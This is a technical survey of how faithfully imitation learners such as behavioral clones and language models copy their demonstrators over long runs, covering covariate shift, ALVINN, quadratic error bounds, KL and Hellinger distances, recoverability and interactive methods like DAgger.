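# How Faithfully Imitation Learners Copy Their Demonstrators Over Long Runs and Continued Training

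## What imitation learning is and how fidelity is measured

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act from records of someone else acting. Engineers have used it for self-driving cars, robots, helicopters and video games, and the first long stage of training a language model is a case of it. It is useful because showing a machine how to drive is much easier than writing a formula that scores good driving. Difficulties arise when the copy runs on its own for a long time. Whether events still go roughly as they would have with the demonstrator in charge depends a good deal on how one measures the similarity.

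Suppose a person drives around a town while a computer records the camera image and the position of the steering wheel ten times a second. The person, called the demonstrator, in effect has a policy, which is a rule that gives a probability to each action in each situation. Imitation learning trains a second policy, the imitator, to act as the person would. The simplest method is behavioral cloning, which trains the imitator to predict the recorded steering position from the camera image. A rollout is one drive by the imitator, and its horizon, written H, is the number of decisions in it. A 100-second drive at ten decisions per second has H = 1,000.

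During training, every image comes from the demonstrator's driving, but in a rollout the imitator's own steering determines the next image. If the imitator drifts slightly left, it gets a view that may appear rarely or never in the recording. This mismatch between the situations in the training data and those the imitator's actions lead to is called covariate shift.

### ALVINN

Covariate shift has been a problem since the field began. ALVINN was a small neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. Pomerleau (1989), in *ALVINN*, trained the first version on 1,200 computer-drawn road images, each paired with the turn that would bring the van back to the road's center. On about 90% of new images, the network came within two units of the right direction on a scale of 45. Pomerleau considered it more informative to let the network steer along a simulated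 road, which it did for several miles without straying. The van then followed a 400-meter path through campus woods at half a meter per second.

Missing on one image in ten was harmless here, even over several miles, probably because the training set held many off-center views together with the steering that corrects them. The image generator produced these views by varying the vehicle's position relative to the road's center. A human driver supplies few of them. The 1989 report already warns that examples of accurate driving are not enough, and that the network also needs examples of returning to the center after a mistake.

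The next version learned from a person at the wheel. *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (Pomerleau, 1990) reported that this took under five minutes and worked at speeds of up to 20 miles per hour. *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, also by Pomerleau, explained how the earlier warning applied here. The person keeps to the middle of the road, so the network never sees a recovery, yet it will sometimes stray when it drives by itself. To supply the missing views, Pomerleau used software that shifted each camera image seven times to the left and seven times to the right, in steps of 0.25 meters, and adjusted the steering label to match. Pomerleau also expected a long straight stretch to erase what the network had learned about curves, and kept a changing set of 200 road scenes to guard against this.

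The shifting trick works because the programmer can use geometry to calculate how a road would look from a meter to the left and what to do there. Few other tasks have a formula for this.

### Language models as behavioral clones

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token, a word or a piece of one, in a vast body of human text. This is behavioral cloning, with the text so far as the situation, the next token as the action and the people who wrote the text as the demonstrator. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) and *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) both treat it as a special case of their general theory. Each action simply adds a token to the end of the text. According to *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), supervised fine-tuning,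 a later stage in which developers train on examples of good answers, relies mainly on the same method.

The tokens a language model writes become part of the text it continues, so a bad sentence on page one is still there when it writes page three. Rohatgi and colleagues compare the resulting loss of quality to a self-driving car slowly drifting off the road. The main difference is that a language model's demonstrator is many writers who have little in common.

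### Four ways to be faithful

The easiest way to check an imitator's fidelity requires no rollout. Engineers hold back some of the demonstrator's recordings from training, present the imitator with each situation in them, and count how often its action matches the demonstrator's. This measures per-step agreement in situations the demonstrator encountered.

A much stricter standard compares whole runs. The learner's and demonstrator's policies, together with the world they act in, each determine a probability for every possible run from the first step to the last. A common measure of how far apart these two distributions are is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. It ranges from 0 to 1. Foster and colleagues use a related measure, the Hellinger distance, whose square is the sum, over all possible runs, of the squared difference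 between the square roots of the two probabilities.

Much of the theory compares the imitator with the demonstrator only by results. It scores each run with a reward and subtracts the imitator's average from the demonstrator's. The demonstrator need not be good, so the imitator can score higher and make the difference negative, even though it has copied the demonstrator poorly.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, focus on rare events. An event that would have been unlikely if the demonstrator had acted the whole time should stay unlikely when the imitator acts. They point out that earlier formal work assumed a world that restarts, like that of a driver who gets a new car after every crash. This assumption fails for a driver with only one car.

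Closeness over whole runs is the strongest of these measures in one respect, because it limits the others. If the total variation distance is 0.01 and the reward for a run lies between 0 and 1, the average reward can fall by at most 0.01. Rohatgi and colleagues state a similar limit using the Hellinger distance. The probability of any single event can also change by at most 0.01, but this limit is loose for rare events, since the chance of an accident could still rise from one in a million to about one in a hundred.

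A small example shows how the measures can differ. A car drives a route of 1,000 steps with one obstacle halfway. The demonstrator passes the obstacle on the left or the right with equal probability and never crashes. A run earns 1 if the car arrives and 0 if it does not. Each of the three copies below is identical to the demonstrator except in the respect named. Disagreement per step is the total variation distance between the copy's and the demonstrator's action probabilities, averaged over the situations the demonstrator encounters.

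| Copy | Disagreement per step | Distance between whole runs | Average reward lost | Chance of a crash (demonstrator: 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always passes on the left | 0.0005 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Hits the obstacle in 1 run out of 100 | 0.00001 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Leaves the road for good with chance 0.001 at each step | 0.001 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

The copy that always passes on the left never produces half of the demonstrator's runs, but this doesn't harm its passengers. The copy that can leave the road at any step agrees with the demonstrator 99.9% of the time, yet it fails to arrive in 63% of runs, because its chance of staying on the road for all 1,000 steps is 0.999^1000, or about 0.37. An engineer who looked only at recorded data would choose the copy that sometimes hits the obstacle, because it has by far the best agreement per step, even though the demonstrator never hits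 the obstacle.

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained a range of networks in a driving simulator and found only a weak correlation between prediction error on recorded data and driving quality. Two models with identical error could drive very differently, partly because average error doesn't show whether errors cancel out or add up over time. After 1,000 uncorrected errors of one centimeter each, a car is typically about 30 centimeters off if each error is to a random side, but 10 meters off if every error is to the left.

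In *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) repeated the comparison with harder routes and more kinds of traffic offense, and found an even worse correlation. They attribute this to the way a car's errors affect what it meets next, but also to the data and the error measure. Recorded driving is almost entirely uneventful, so the average error barely reflects how a model handles emergencies. Squared error can also be the same for a swerve into an empty lane and a swerve into an occupied one. Giving more weight to errors where the model was uncertain improved the correlation by over 13%, but only partly solved the problem.

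### The chain rule for KL divergence

One per-step measure does add up exactly to a whole-run measure. The KL divergence from a distribution P to a distribution Q is the average, over outcomes drawn from P, of the logarithm of P's probability divided by Q's:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) · log [ P(x) / Q(x) ]

It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

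Now let P be the distribution of whole runs under the demonstrator and Q the distribution under the imitator, and write p(a | s) and q(a | s) for the probabilities that the two policies give to action a in situation s. The probability of a run is a product. It contains one factor for each action and one factor for each response of the world. Both policies act in the same world, so in the ratio P/Q the world's factors cancel and only the action factors remain. The logarithm turns their product into a sum. Averaging over the demonstrator's runs gives the chain rule, which Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026), in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL*, use as the basis of their analysis:

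KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ (from step 1 to step H) of the average, over the demonstrator's situations s at that step, of KL( p(· | s) ‖ q(· | s) )

A divergence of 0.001 nats per step adds up to 1 nat over 1,000 steps. The copy that can leave the road at any step is very close to this case, since its divergence per step is −log 0.999, or 0.0010005 nats. One nat means that a typical run of the demonstrator is about 2.7 times less probable under the imitator. To relate this to outcomes, Xu and colleagues use Pinsker's inequality, by which total variation distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence. For 1 nat the limit is 0.71, and the true distance in the example was 0.63, so a divergence that looks negligible at each step can still allow more than half of runs to be ruined.

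In the worst case, bringing the limit down to 0.01 requires the whole run to diverge by no more than 0.0002 nats, or 0.0000002 per step. The copy that leaves the road would reach a distance of 0.01 if its chance of leaving were 0.00001 per step.

If the divergence per step is fixed, the total divergence grows in proportion to the number of steps, H. The better-known bound, which grows with the square of H, relates the rate of wrong actions to the reward lost. The driving experiments do not contradict the chain rule, because they measured squared steering error, which is not a KL divergence.

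Behavioral cloning with the logarithmic loss, the usual choice for language models, minimizes this whole-run divergence. The loss is the average of −log q(a | s) over the recorded actions. Expected loss equals the KL divergence plus the demonstrator's entropy, which is the part of the demonstrator's behavior that nobody could predict (Wang and Yang, 2026, *A Recipe for Physical Action Model Training*). On the same data the entropy is the same for every imitator, so the difference in loss between two imitators equals the difference in their divergences. Across different data the entropy can change, so a lower loss doesn't always mean a lower divergence. In one of the paper's calculated examples, a fixed policy moves to a new mix of situations where the demonstrator is more predictable, and its loss falls by 0.065 nats while its divergence rises by 0.042. Nobody knows the exact entropy of human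 text, so a developer can tell which of two models is closer to the writers, but not how close either one is.

### The other direction

KL divergence is not symmetric. The divergence from imitator to demonstrator, KL(Q ‖ P), has its own chain rule, with the average taken over the situations the imitator reaches. It is infinite if the imitator ever does something to which the demonstrator gives zero probability. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (Liu, Wei and Zimmert, 2026) uses this divergence to measure risk.

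The direction of the divergence determines which of two copies in the table appears more faithful. From demonstrator to imitator, the copy that hits the obstacle in one run out of 100 has a divergence of only 0.01 nats, while the copy that always passes on the left has an infinite divergence because it never produces a run on the right. From imitator to demonstrator, the copy that always passes on the left has a divergence of 0.69 nats, while the one that occasionally crashes has an infinite divergence because the demonstrator never crashes. The first direction averages over the demonstrator's runs, which contain no crashes, so crashes affect it only by slightly lowering the probability that the imitator gives to those runs. What the imitator does during or after a crash makes no further difference.

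The direction of the divergence affects which policy training produces when no available policy matches the demonstrator. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a racing driver who steers sometimes left and sometimes right of an obstacle. A learner that can only represent steering angles as a single bell curve of fixed width settles on the middle and drives into the obstacle. The paper also analyzes a toy problem in which the demonstrator picks action a or b with equal chance. The learner can always pick a, always pick b, or mix a and b with a third action c that the demonstrator never takes. Minimizing the divergence from demonstrator to imitator selects the mixture, because each of the other policies omits one of the demonstrator's actions. Minimizing the divergence in the opposite direction selects a policy that always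 picks a or always picks b. If the learner can represent the demonstrator exactly, both divergences are zero at the same policy.

For events that only the imitator would cause, the relevant divergence is therefore the one from imitator to demonstrator, but it gives only modest protection. Suppose the divergence over a whole run is 0.01 nats and an accident has a one-in-a-million chance under the demonstrator. If the divergence is measured from demonstrator to imitator, the accident can have a chance of about 1% under the imitator. If it is measured from imitator to demonstrator, the maximum is about 0.16%. For an accident with a one-in-a-trillion chance under the demonstrator, the first maximum stays at about 1% and the second drops only to about 0.05%. Cohen and colleagues prove a bound on the divergence from imitator to demonstrator and, separately, a bound on the probability of the event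 itself.

Behavioral cloning cannot simply switch to the imitator-to-demonstrator direction, because recordings of a human do not include the probabilities the human would have given to the actions the imitator chose. The switch is more feasible in distillation, where one language model copies another and the original's probabilities can be inspected. Liu and colleagues prove that, in this setting, runs generated by the original alone can be enough to learn well in that direction. When only the probabilities of the original's own actions are available, their proof assumes a limit on how much more probable any run can be under any candidate imitator than under the original. That assumption already rules out events that only the imitator would cause.

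## Why small errors can grow with the square of the run length

In statistics, covariate shift means that a predictor's inputs change between training and use while the correct answer to any given input stays the same. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) formally assumes that the correct answer stays the same. In imitation learning, the inputs are situations, and the correct answer is whatever the demonstrator would do.

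To make this exact, write d_t(s) for the probability that the demonstrator is in situation s at step t, and average over the run:

d(s) = (1/H) · [ d_1(s) + d_2(s) + … + d_H(s) ]

The imitator's rollouts give a similar average, d′(s). Covariate shift is the difference between d and d′. The imitator's actions cause this shift, so nobody knows d′ before the imitator runs. In most of statistics the shift comes from outside, as when a hospital adopts a model trained on another hospital's patients.

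*An Invitation to Imitation*, a draft textbook chapter, gives an example of this effect from a racing game. A simple linear predictor learned to steer from screenshots of a person's driving. Its error on held-out images was close to its training error, so overfitting was not the problem, but it still failed three or four times per lap. More recordings of the same kind did not fix this.

### Deriving the bound

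Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Assume that the demonstrator always takes the same action in a given situation and that each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1. Let e_t be the probability that the imitator picks a different action from the demonstrator's in the situations the demonstrator encounters at step t. Let e be the average of e_t over the H steps of the run, so that these probabilities add up to H × e.

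Until its first wrong action, the imitator meets the same situations as the demonstrator would. The chance that its first wrong action comes at step t is therefore at most e_t. From then on it may be in situations that the recordings lack, and the training error gives no information about what it does there. The worst case is that it pays the full cost of 1 at step t and at every later step, which makes H − t + 1 steps. Multiplying each chance by its cost and adding up gives

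extra cost ≤ H·e_1 + (H−1)·e_2 + … + 1·e_H ≤ H · (e_1 + … + e_H) = H²e

One H counts the chances to make an error, and the other counts the steps that a single error can ruin.

Take a run of 1,000 steps and an error rate of 0.0001. The chance of leaving the demonstrator's path is at most 1,000 × 0.0001, or 10%. If the errors are spread evenly, a departure comes on average about halfway and ruins about 500 steps, so the average loss is about 50 steps. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give a slightly finer sum, in which each possible first error counts only if no error came before it. For an error rate of 0.0001 at every step, that sum gives these values:

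| Steps in the run | Chance of at least one error | Average steps lost if an error ruins the rest | Average steps lost if each error costs one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 48 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 3,679 | 1 |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | about 90,000 | 10 |

Lengthening a run from 100 to 1,000 steps multiplies the loss by almost 100. The growth then slows, because the number of steps lost cannot exceed the length of the run. In a run of 100,000 steps, the imitator typically goes wrong a tenth of the way in and does not recover.

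The squared growth also depends on losses adding up step by step. If a whole run earns a single score between 0 and 1, such as whether the car arrived, one error can lower the score by at most 1, and the bound falls to the error rate times H. Foster and colleagues give the general bound as the error rate times H times the largest total reward a run can earn.

### A problem that reaches the bound

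The derivation assumes the worst at several points, but an example with three situations shows that the true worst case is no milder. In the example, from the lecture slides *Imitation Learning & Behavioral Cloning* (Janson, 2024), the run effectively starts at a fork. One action leads to a road that gives 1 point per step, and the other leads to a ditch that gives nothing. The demonstrator always takes the road and earns H − 1 points.

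At the fork, the imitator takes the ditch with probability He, which is 0.1 for the numbers above. It drives perfectly on the road, but once in the ditch it keeps choosing an action that leaves it there. The demonstrator never visits the ditch, so the imitator's only error in situations the demonstrator visits is the one at the fork. That is a 10% chance of error at one step out of 1,000, or an average of 0.0001 per step. The average loss is 0.1 × 999 = 99.9 points, against a bound of 100. This is about twice the 48 steps in the table because this imitator can enter the ditch only at the start, when an error loses the most points.

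An imitator's errors can multiply even in situations that were common in its training. Vodrahalli (2017), in *Imitation Learning*, describes a game with two buttons, 0 and 1, and a picture of a 0 or a 1 in each round. In the first round, the correct button is the one in the picture. After that, it is 1 if the picture differs from the previous correct button and 0 if they match. The demonstrator never errs, so its last press is always the previous correct button, and an imitator can learn to compare the picture with its own last press. After one slip, this rule gives the wrong answer every round until another slip corrects it. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, quote a formula by Kääriäinen for sequences of this kind. For 1,000 rounds and an error rate of 0.0001, it gives about 47 wrong answers on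 average, even though every combination of picture and last press was common in training.

### When one mistake costs at most five steps

Many mistakes are less serious. Suppose a car always returns to its path within 5 steps of a wrong move. In the sum above, 5 replaces every larger weight, so the total is at most 5He. For 1,000 steps and an error rate of 0.0001, that is at most half a lost step instead of about 50. Doubling the length of the run only doubles this limit. *An Invitation to Imitation* therefore advises treating the horizon in the bound as the length of time over which one mistake can spread, which may be much shorter than the run.

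Recoverability makes this idea precise. Compare two ways of continuing from some situation. In one, the demonstrator acts from now on. In the other, someone takes a single arbitrary action and the demonstrator acts from the next step on. The recoverability constant u is the largest extra cost that the single action can cause, over all situations, actions and steps. A small u means that the demonstrator can cheaply repair any one mistake. Ross and colleagues prove that

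extra cost ≤ u · H · e′

where e′ is the imitator's error rate in the situations that the imitator itself reaches.

In the proof, the imitator chooses the first k actions of a run and the demonstrator chooses the rest. Raising k from 0 to H turns the demonstrator's run into the imitator's one step at a time. Each increase changes who chooses a single action, and the demonstrator chooses all later actions either way. The cost therefore rises by at most u, and only if the imitator's action differs from the demonstrator's. Adding up the H changes gives the bound.

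Behavioral cloning minimizes the error rate in the demonstrator's situations, whereas e′ is the error rate in the imitator's own. The two differ greatly in a version of the fork problem where the demonstrator's action in the ditch leads straight back to the road. Here u is 1, since the demonstrator would lose only one point in the ditch. The imitator still loses 99.9 points on average, because no recording included the way out. Its error rate is 0.0001 in the demonstrator's situations but 0.1 in its own, and 1 × 1,000 × 0.1 is again 100. Recoverability describes how well the demonstrator could recover from a mistake, but a demonstrator who never makes one gives the imitator no examples of recovery. DAgger is designed to supply those examples by having the demonstrator label situations that the imitator has reached.

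The constant u is small when the demonstrator can get back to its usual situations within a few steps of any mistake, as it can after drifting 20 centimeters toward the curb. If the car drives off a bridge, all the remaining steps are lost, so u is close to H, and the bound again grows with the square of the horizon even if e′ is small.

### The three regimes of Spencer and colleagues

Whether a low e leads to a low e′ depends partly on what the recordings cover. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, measure coverage by the ratio d′(s)/d(s), which is how many times as often the imitator visits a situation s as the demonstrator does. If this ratio never exceeds some number C, then e′ is at most C times e, and the recoverability bound becomes HCue. The older bound of H²e still holds, so the extra cost is at most the smaller of the two.

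With C = 10, u = 5 and the usual numbers, the limit is 5 lost steps instead of 100. With C = 1,000, the new expression gives 500, which is worse than 100. Coverage therefore improves the guarantee only if C times u is less than H. This condition can fail even if the demonstrator has visited every situation at some time.

Spencer and colleagues combine coverage with realizability, the assumption that the learner can represent the demonstrator's policy exactly. They assume unlimited data, so any remaining error comes from the learner's limits.

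| Regime | Can the learner represent the demonstrator? | Is C finite? | Extra cost of behavioral cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | Not needed | None, since e goes to 0 |
| Middle ("Goldilocks") | No | Yes | At most the smaller of HCue and H²e |
| Hard | No | No | Up to the order of H²e |

Standard simulated benchmarks turned out to be easy for plain behavioral cloning. Spencer and colleagues trained a clone on 25 recorded runs of a demonstrator that was itself a trained program. The clone matched the demonstrator's perfect score of 500 at balancing a pole. On a simulated one-legged hopper, it averaged 3,258 against the demonstrator's 3,554. It did worst on a four-legged robot, averaging 3,353 against 4,186, though scores there varied widely for both. Some earlier papers had reported that cloning did badly on such tasks. When Spencer and colleagues repeated those experiments with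 better optimization and different networks, cloning did reasonably well, so at least some of the apparent compounding error came from poor training.

Realizability often fails outside simulators because the demonstrator has information the learner lacks. *An Invitation to Imitation* describes a drone that flew through a forest by reacting to its current camera image. It would dodge a tree, lose sight of it, and then hit it sideways while avoiding the next one. A pilot remembers the first tree, but a policy that sees only the current image can't, however many flights it learns from.

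Spencer and colleagues speculate that the middle regime is relatively common in real-world applications, but they report no value of C for any real system. They propose a method for this regime that runs the imitator in a simulator to find out where it goes, gives more weight to the demonstrator's recordings from those places, retrains, and repeats. In theory, this reduces the loss to the order of uHe without new demonstrations, provided the estimated weights are accurate. The benchmarks were too easy to test the method because cloning alone left almost nothing to improve.

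A task is in the hard regime when a limited learner can reach places where the demonstrator never goes. The forest flight would be in this regime if the pilot never came near a tree. The regime therefore depends on the recordings and the learner as well as the task. A driver who always keeps to the center of the road leaves a limited learner in the hard regime. Pomerleau's shifted camera images moved ALVINN toward the middle regime.

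### A worst case for one measure of error

People still often use the quadratic bound to explain how small errors can grow over long runs. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026), for example, cites it for language models that carry out multi-step tasks. But the bound is only an upper limit on the loss of an imitator with a given rate of wrong actions, and it doesn't predict how much a particular imitator will lose.

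It also fails if engineers measure the error rate over the wrong mix of situations. The derivation needs an average over the situations the demonstrator meets, weighted by how often the demonstrator meets them. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Behavioral Cloning via Robust Stationary Distribution Correction* (2026) notes that when the data has other proportions, one can construct cases where the training loss puts no limit on the shortfall. For example, if someone cut the fork out of the recordings, the imitator could have zero training error and still go into the ditch every time.

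Counting wrong actions makes little sense when actions are continuous. A steering angle almost never matches the demonstrator's exactly, so e is close to 1 and the bound is too loose to be useful. *Why Continuous Behavioral Cloning Fails Exponentially*, a blog article, explains that small differences in such actions can grow exponentially with the run length.

Even for discrete actions, the imitator in the fork example is odd, because it takes the ditch 10% of the time although every recording shows the demonstrator taking the road. As Rajaraman and colleagues point out, behavioral cloning loses nothing on this problem after a single demonstration. Part of the quadratic growth comes from holding the average error fixed. At 2,000 steps, an average error of 0.0001 allows a 20% chance of taking the ditch, so the longer run has a worse imitator. If that chance stayed at 10%, the loss would only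 double. The growth in the earlier table comes from the longer run itself, because that imitator has the same chance of an error at every step.

Rajaraman and colleagues prove that quadratic growth is unavoidable on some problems. With N demonstrations, S possible situations and runs of H steps, any learner loses reward at least on the order of SH²/N on these problems, even if it can question the demonstrator during its own runs. A run twice as long then needs four times as many demonstrations to keep the loss the same. In their setting, the demonstrator can follow a different rule at each step, so what the learner finds out about one step may not help with the next. Foster and colleagues show that behavioral cloning with the logarithmic loss needs only a linear increase in demonstrations as runs get longer, provided that one policy serves for all steps and the learner can represent a deterministic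 demonstrator. Under the same conditions, it needs no increase if the total reward of a run has a fixed limit.

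## When longer runs cost nothing extra, and when the model class is wrong

The H²e bound takes the imitator's error rate as given. Foster and colleagues instead fix the number of demonstrations and work out how good the trained imitator will be. If the learner can represent the demonstrator's policy, behavioral cloning with the logarithmic loss produces runs whose distribution is close to the demonstrator's, and the bound on the distance between the two distributions does not contain H.

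### Each run as one sample

The world's contribution to a run's probability is the same for every policy, so the policy with the lowest logarithmic loss is the one that makes the recorded runs most probable as wholes. Minimizing this loss is therefore maximum likelihood estimation on n independent samples, each of which is a whole run. The argument is the same for runs of any length.

Suppose the learner chooses among M candidate policies, one of which is the demonstrator's. Take a wrong candidate whose runs lie at squared Hellinger distance D² from the demonstrator's. Training can pick it only if it makes the n recorded runs at least as probable as the true policy does. The chance of this is at most (1 − D²/2)^n, which is less than e^(−nD²/2). With at most M wrong candidates, the chance that training picks one at this distance or farther is at most M·e^(−nD²/2). Setting this equal to a small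 failure probability δ and solving for D² gives

D² ≤ 2 · log(M/δ) / n

With a million candidates, 10,000 demonstrations and δ = 1%, D² is at most 0.0037, whether a run has 100 steps or 100,000.

The next step turns this distance into lost reward. Assume that the demonstrator is deterministic, meaning that it always takes the same action in a given situation at a given step. Let ρ be the chance that the imitator disagrees with it at least once in a run. One can calculate ρ by following the demonstrator's runs and checking whether the imitator would have acted differently anywhere, or by following the imitator's runs and checking the demonstrator. Both give the same number, because the two runs are identical until the first disagreement. Recordings of the demonstrator are therefore enough to estimate how often the imitator will leave the demonstrator's path, and covariate shift adds no penalty.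 Foster and colleagues prove that ρ is at most 4D². A run with a disagreement can lose at most R, the largest total reward, so

lost reward ≤ R · ρ ≤ 4R · D² ≤ 8R · log(M/δ) / n

If each run earns a score between 0 and 1, the limit in the example is 0.015. The older analysis first limits the average error per step to the order of log(M/δ)/n, about 0.0018 here, and then multiplies by R and H. For 1,000 steps that gives 1.8, which is too large to be informative when scores lie between 0 and 1.

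### Where the run length comes back in

Dependence on H can return through R and M. If the demonstrator earns up to 1 point per step, R equals H. If every step has its own policy, with m candidates for each, then M is m^H and log M is H · log m. In the table, L is log M when all steps share one policy, and l is log m. The table omits constants and minor logarithmic factors.

| Demonstrator | Policy | Reward for a run | Limit on lost reward | Demonstrations needed for the same loss if the run doubles in length |
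|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | Shared by all steps | At most 1 in total | L/n | The same |
| Deterministic | Shared by all steps | Up to 1 per step | H·L/n | Twice as many |
| Deterministic | Separate for each step | At most 1 in total | H·l/n | Twice as many |
| Deterministic | Separate for each step | Up to 1 per step | H²·l/n | Four times as many |
| Random | Shared by all steps | At most 1 in total | √(L/n) | The same |
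| Random | Shared by all steps | Up to 1 per step | H·√(L/n) | Four times as many |

Using a separate policy for each step brings back the H² factor that Rajaraman and colleagues proved unavoidable. With one policy shared across all steps, the loss as a fraction of the total reward does not depend on H in any row.

A random demonstrator is harder to copy because the learner has to estimate how often it takes each action. One recorded action can rule out a candidate that would never take it, but telling a fair coin from one that lands heads 51% of the time takes thousands of flips. With the numbers used above, and ignoring constants, the limit rises from about 0.002 to about 0.04, and halving it takes four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many.

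How much this matters depends on how much the demonstrator's random choices change its expected reward, which σ² measures. The full bound for random demonstrators is of the order of √(σ²L/n) + R·L/n. If a driver passes an obstacle on the left or right at random and arrives safely either way, σ² is zero and only the smaller term, R·L/n, remains. In the worst case, σ² is R². Foster and colleagues show that no method can do better in general, even one that questions the demonstrator during training.

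### What questioning the demonstrator can add

Foster and colleagues find less reason to use interactive methods such as DAgger for long runs than earlier theory suggested, although researchers had recommended them since about 2010. They construct a problem with two situations, two actions and two candidate policies, in which the demonstrator can repair any mistake with a loss of 1 point. Every learner, interactive or not, still loses reward on the order of H/n. Cloning with a shared policy already achieves this rate when the demonstrator is deterministic, so interaction cannot improve the rate for all policy classes at once.

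Interaction with the demonstrator can help in particular policy classes. When each step has its own policy, a version of DAgger reduces the limit from H²·l/n to u·H·l/n, where u is the recoverability constant. With u = 5 and H = 1,000 steps, the limit is 200 times lower. Foster and colleagues also describe a two-step task in which the demonstrator's first action follows a very complicated random rule, but the right response to that action is simple. An offline learner has to copy the complicated rule, while an interactive learner can get the first action wrong and learn how to correct it.

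The comparison also depends on whether one counts whole runs or labeled situations. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (Li and Zhang, 2024) counts labeled situations. In its variant of DAgger, the expert labels one randomly chosen step per rollout. After N labels, the loss is at most on the order of u·H·L/N. For cloning, N recorded steps make only N/H demonstrations, so the limit is on the order of R·H·L/N. By these limits, interaction is the cheaper way to reach a given loss if a label costs less than R/u times as much as a recorded step. If R is 1,000 points and u = 5, a label could cost up to 200 times as much. In four simulated robot tasks with 1,000 steps per run, the interactive method matched or beat cloning on several tasks with half as many labels, though it gained less on the easier ones.

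### Experiments with runs of 50 to 500 steps

Foster and colleagues tested their prediction with trained neural networks as demonstrators. Each imitator had the same architecture as its demonstrator but started from random weights, so it could in principle represent the demonstrator exactly. They scaled the rewards so that the demonstrator averaged at most 1 at every run length.

In Walker2d, the imitator controls the joints of a stick figure to make it walk. BeamRider is an Atari shooting game with nine actions. As the run length H rose from 50 to 500 with the number of demonstrations fixed, the imitator's shortfall stayed about the same in Walker2d and fell slightly in BeamRider. The authors suggest that longer runs helped in BeamRider because they contain more data. A demonstration with ten times as many steps records ten times as many actions, and both tasks require the same skill throughout.

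In the language task, however, the shortfall grew with H, the number of symbols still to write. A small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, received a string of opening and closing brackets of three kinds and had to complete it so that every bracket closed in the right order. A valid string scored 1 and an invalid one 0. Foster and colleagues argue that this growth does not contradict the theorem, because longer strings require a more complex policy and so a larger L. As evidence, they multiplied together the sizes of the demonstrator's weight matrices, a rough measure of complexity, and found that the product also grew with H. In a simple driving game, both the shortfall and the complexity measure grew only a little. These results fit the explanation, but a correlation is weak evidence about the cause. Sharing one policy across steps also does not guarantee a fixed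 L, and ordinary text may be more like the bracket task than the walking task.

In one training run of the walker with the logarithmic loss, both the Hellinger distance and the loss on held-out recordings tracked the reward well. When the experimenters trained with squared error instead, the Hellinger distance still predicted the reward, but some policies with nearly the same held-out error had very different rewards.

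### Limits that remain when the learner can represent the demonstrator

The guarantee needs more data than people usually have, at least if one counts every parameter setting as a separate policy. A network with a million 16-bit parameters has 2^16,000,000 settings, so L is about 11 million. For a score between 0 and 1, the limit would fall below 1 only after about 89 million demonstrations. The imitators in the experiments learned from a few hundred, so the theorem predicts how their performance changes with run length much better than it predicts the performance itself. Finer measures of complexity help in simple cases, such as policies that score actions by a weighted sum of d features, where L is roughly d.

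The theorem also applies to the policy with the lowest loss, which training may not find. If the trained policy's loss is x nats per run above that minimum, the lost reward can increase by up to the order of R·x. An excess of 0.001 nats per step adds up to 1 nat over 1,000 steps, so the theorem no longer guarantees anything useful after about that many steps.

*The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the choice of distance matters too. On some problems, any learner that must pick one of the candidate policies has a whole-run KL divergence of at least H/(4n) with probability at least 1/4, even when it can represent the demonstrator. The Hellinger distance can still be small. For example, suppose one kind of prompt turns up once in n demonstrations, and the imitator gives the right answer to it a probability of only e^(−H). This adds H/n to the KL divergence but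 at most 2/n to the squared Hellinger distance.

For language models, Chen and colleagues therefore propose measuring instead how often the demonstrator produces an answer that is at least N times less probable under the imitator than under the demonstrator. Such answers are likely to be missing when a developer draws N answers from the model and keeps the best. In the theory, maximum likelihood makes this frequency small without an explicit dependence on H. In experiments with a graph-reasoning task, the KL divergence after training grew in proportion to sequence length, while the frequency of missing answers did not. Ordinary gradient training can still bring back the dependence on length, since on some problems the frequency after T updates is at least on the order of H/(T · log N). Dividing each update by a term that grows with the update's size removes this dependence in the simplified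 models the paper analyzes. A low value of this measure shows that good answers are available among many tries, which is weaker than fidelity in a single run.

Everything so far assumes that the recorded behavior is the behavior one wants. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) considers a demonstrator that takes a random action with probability η at each step, while the learner tries to match the reward the demonstrator would get without the noise. The number of demonstrations that cloning needs can then grow like (1 − η)^(−H). With 1% noise and 1,000 steps, only about 1 recording in 23,000 contains no random action, so the recordings may hardly ever show what the noise-free demonstrator would do late in a run. If the learner can question the noisy demonstrator during its own runs, the number needed grows at most polynomially in H. The basic version of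 this result assumes that the learner knows how the noise behaves.

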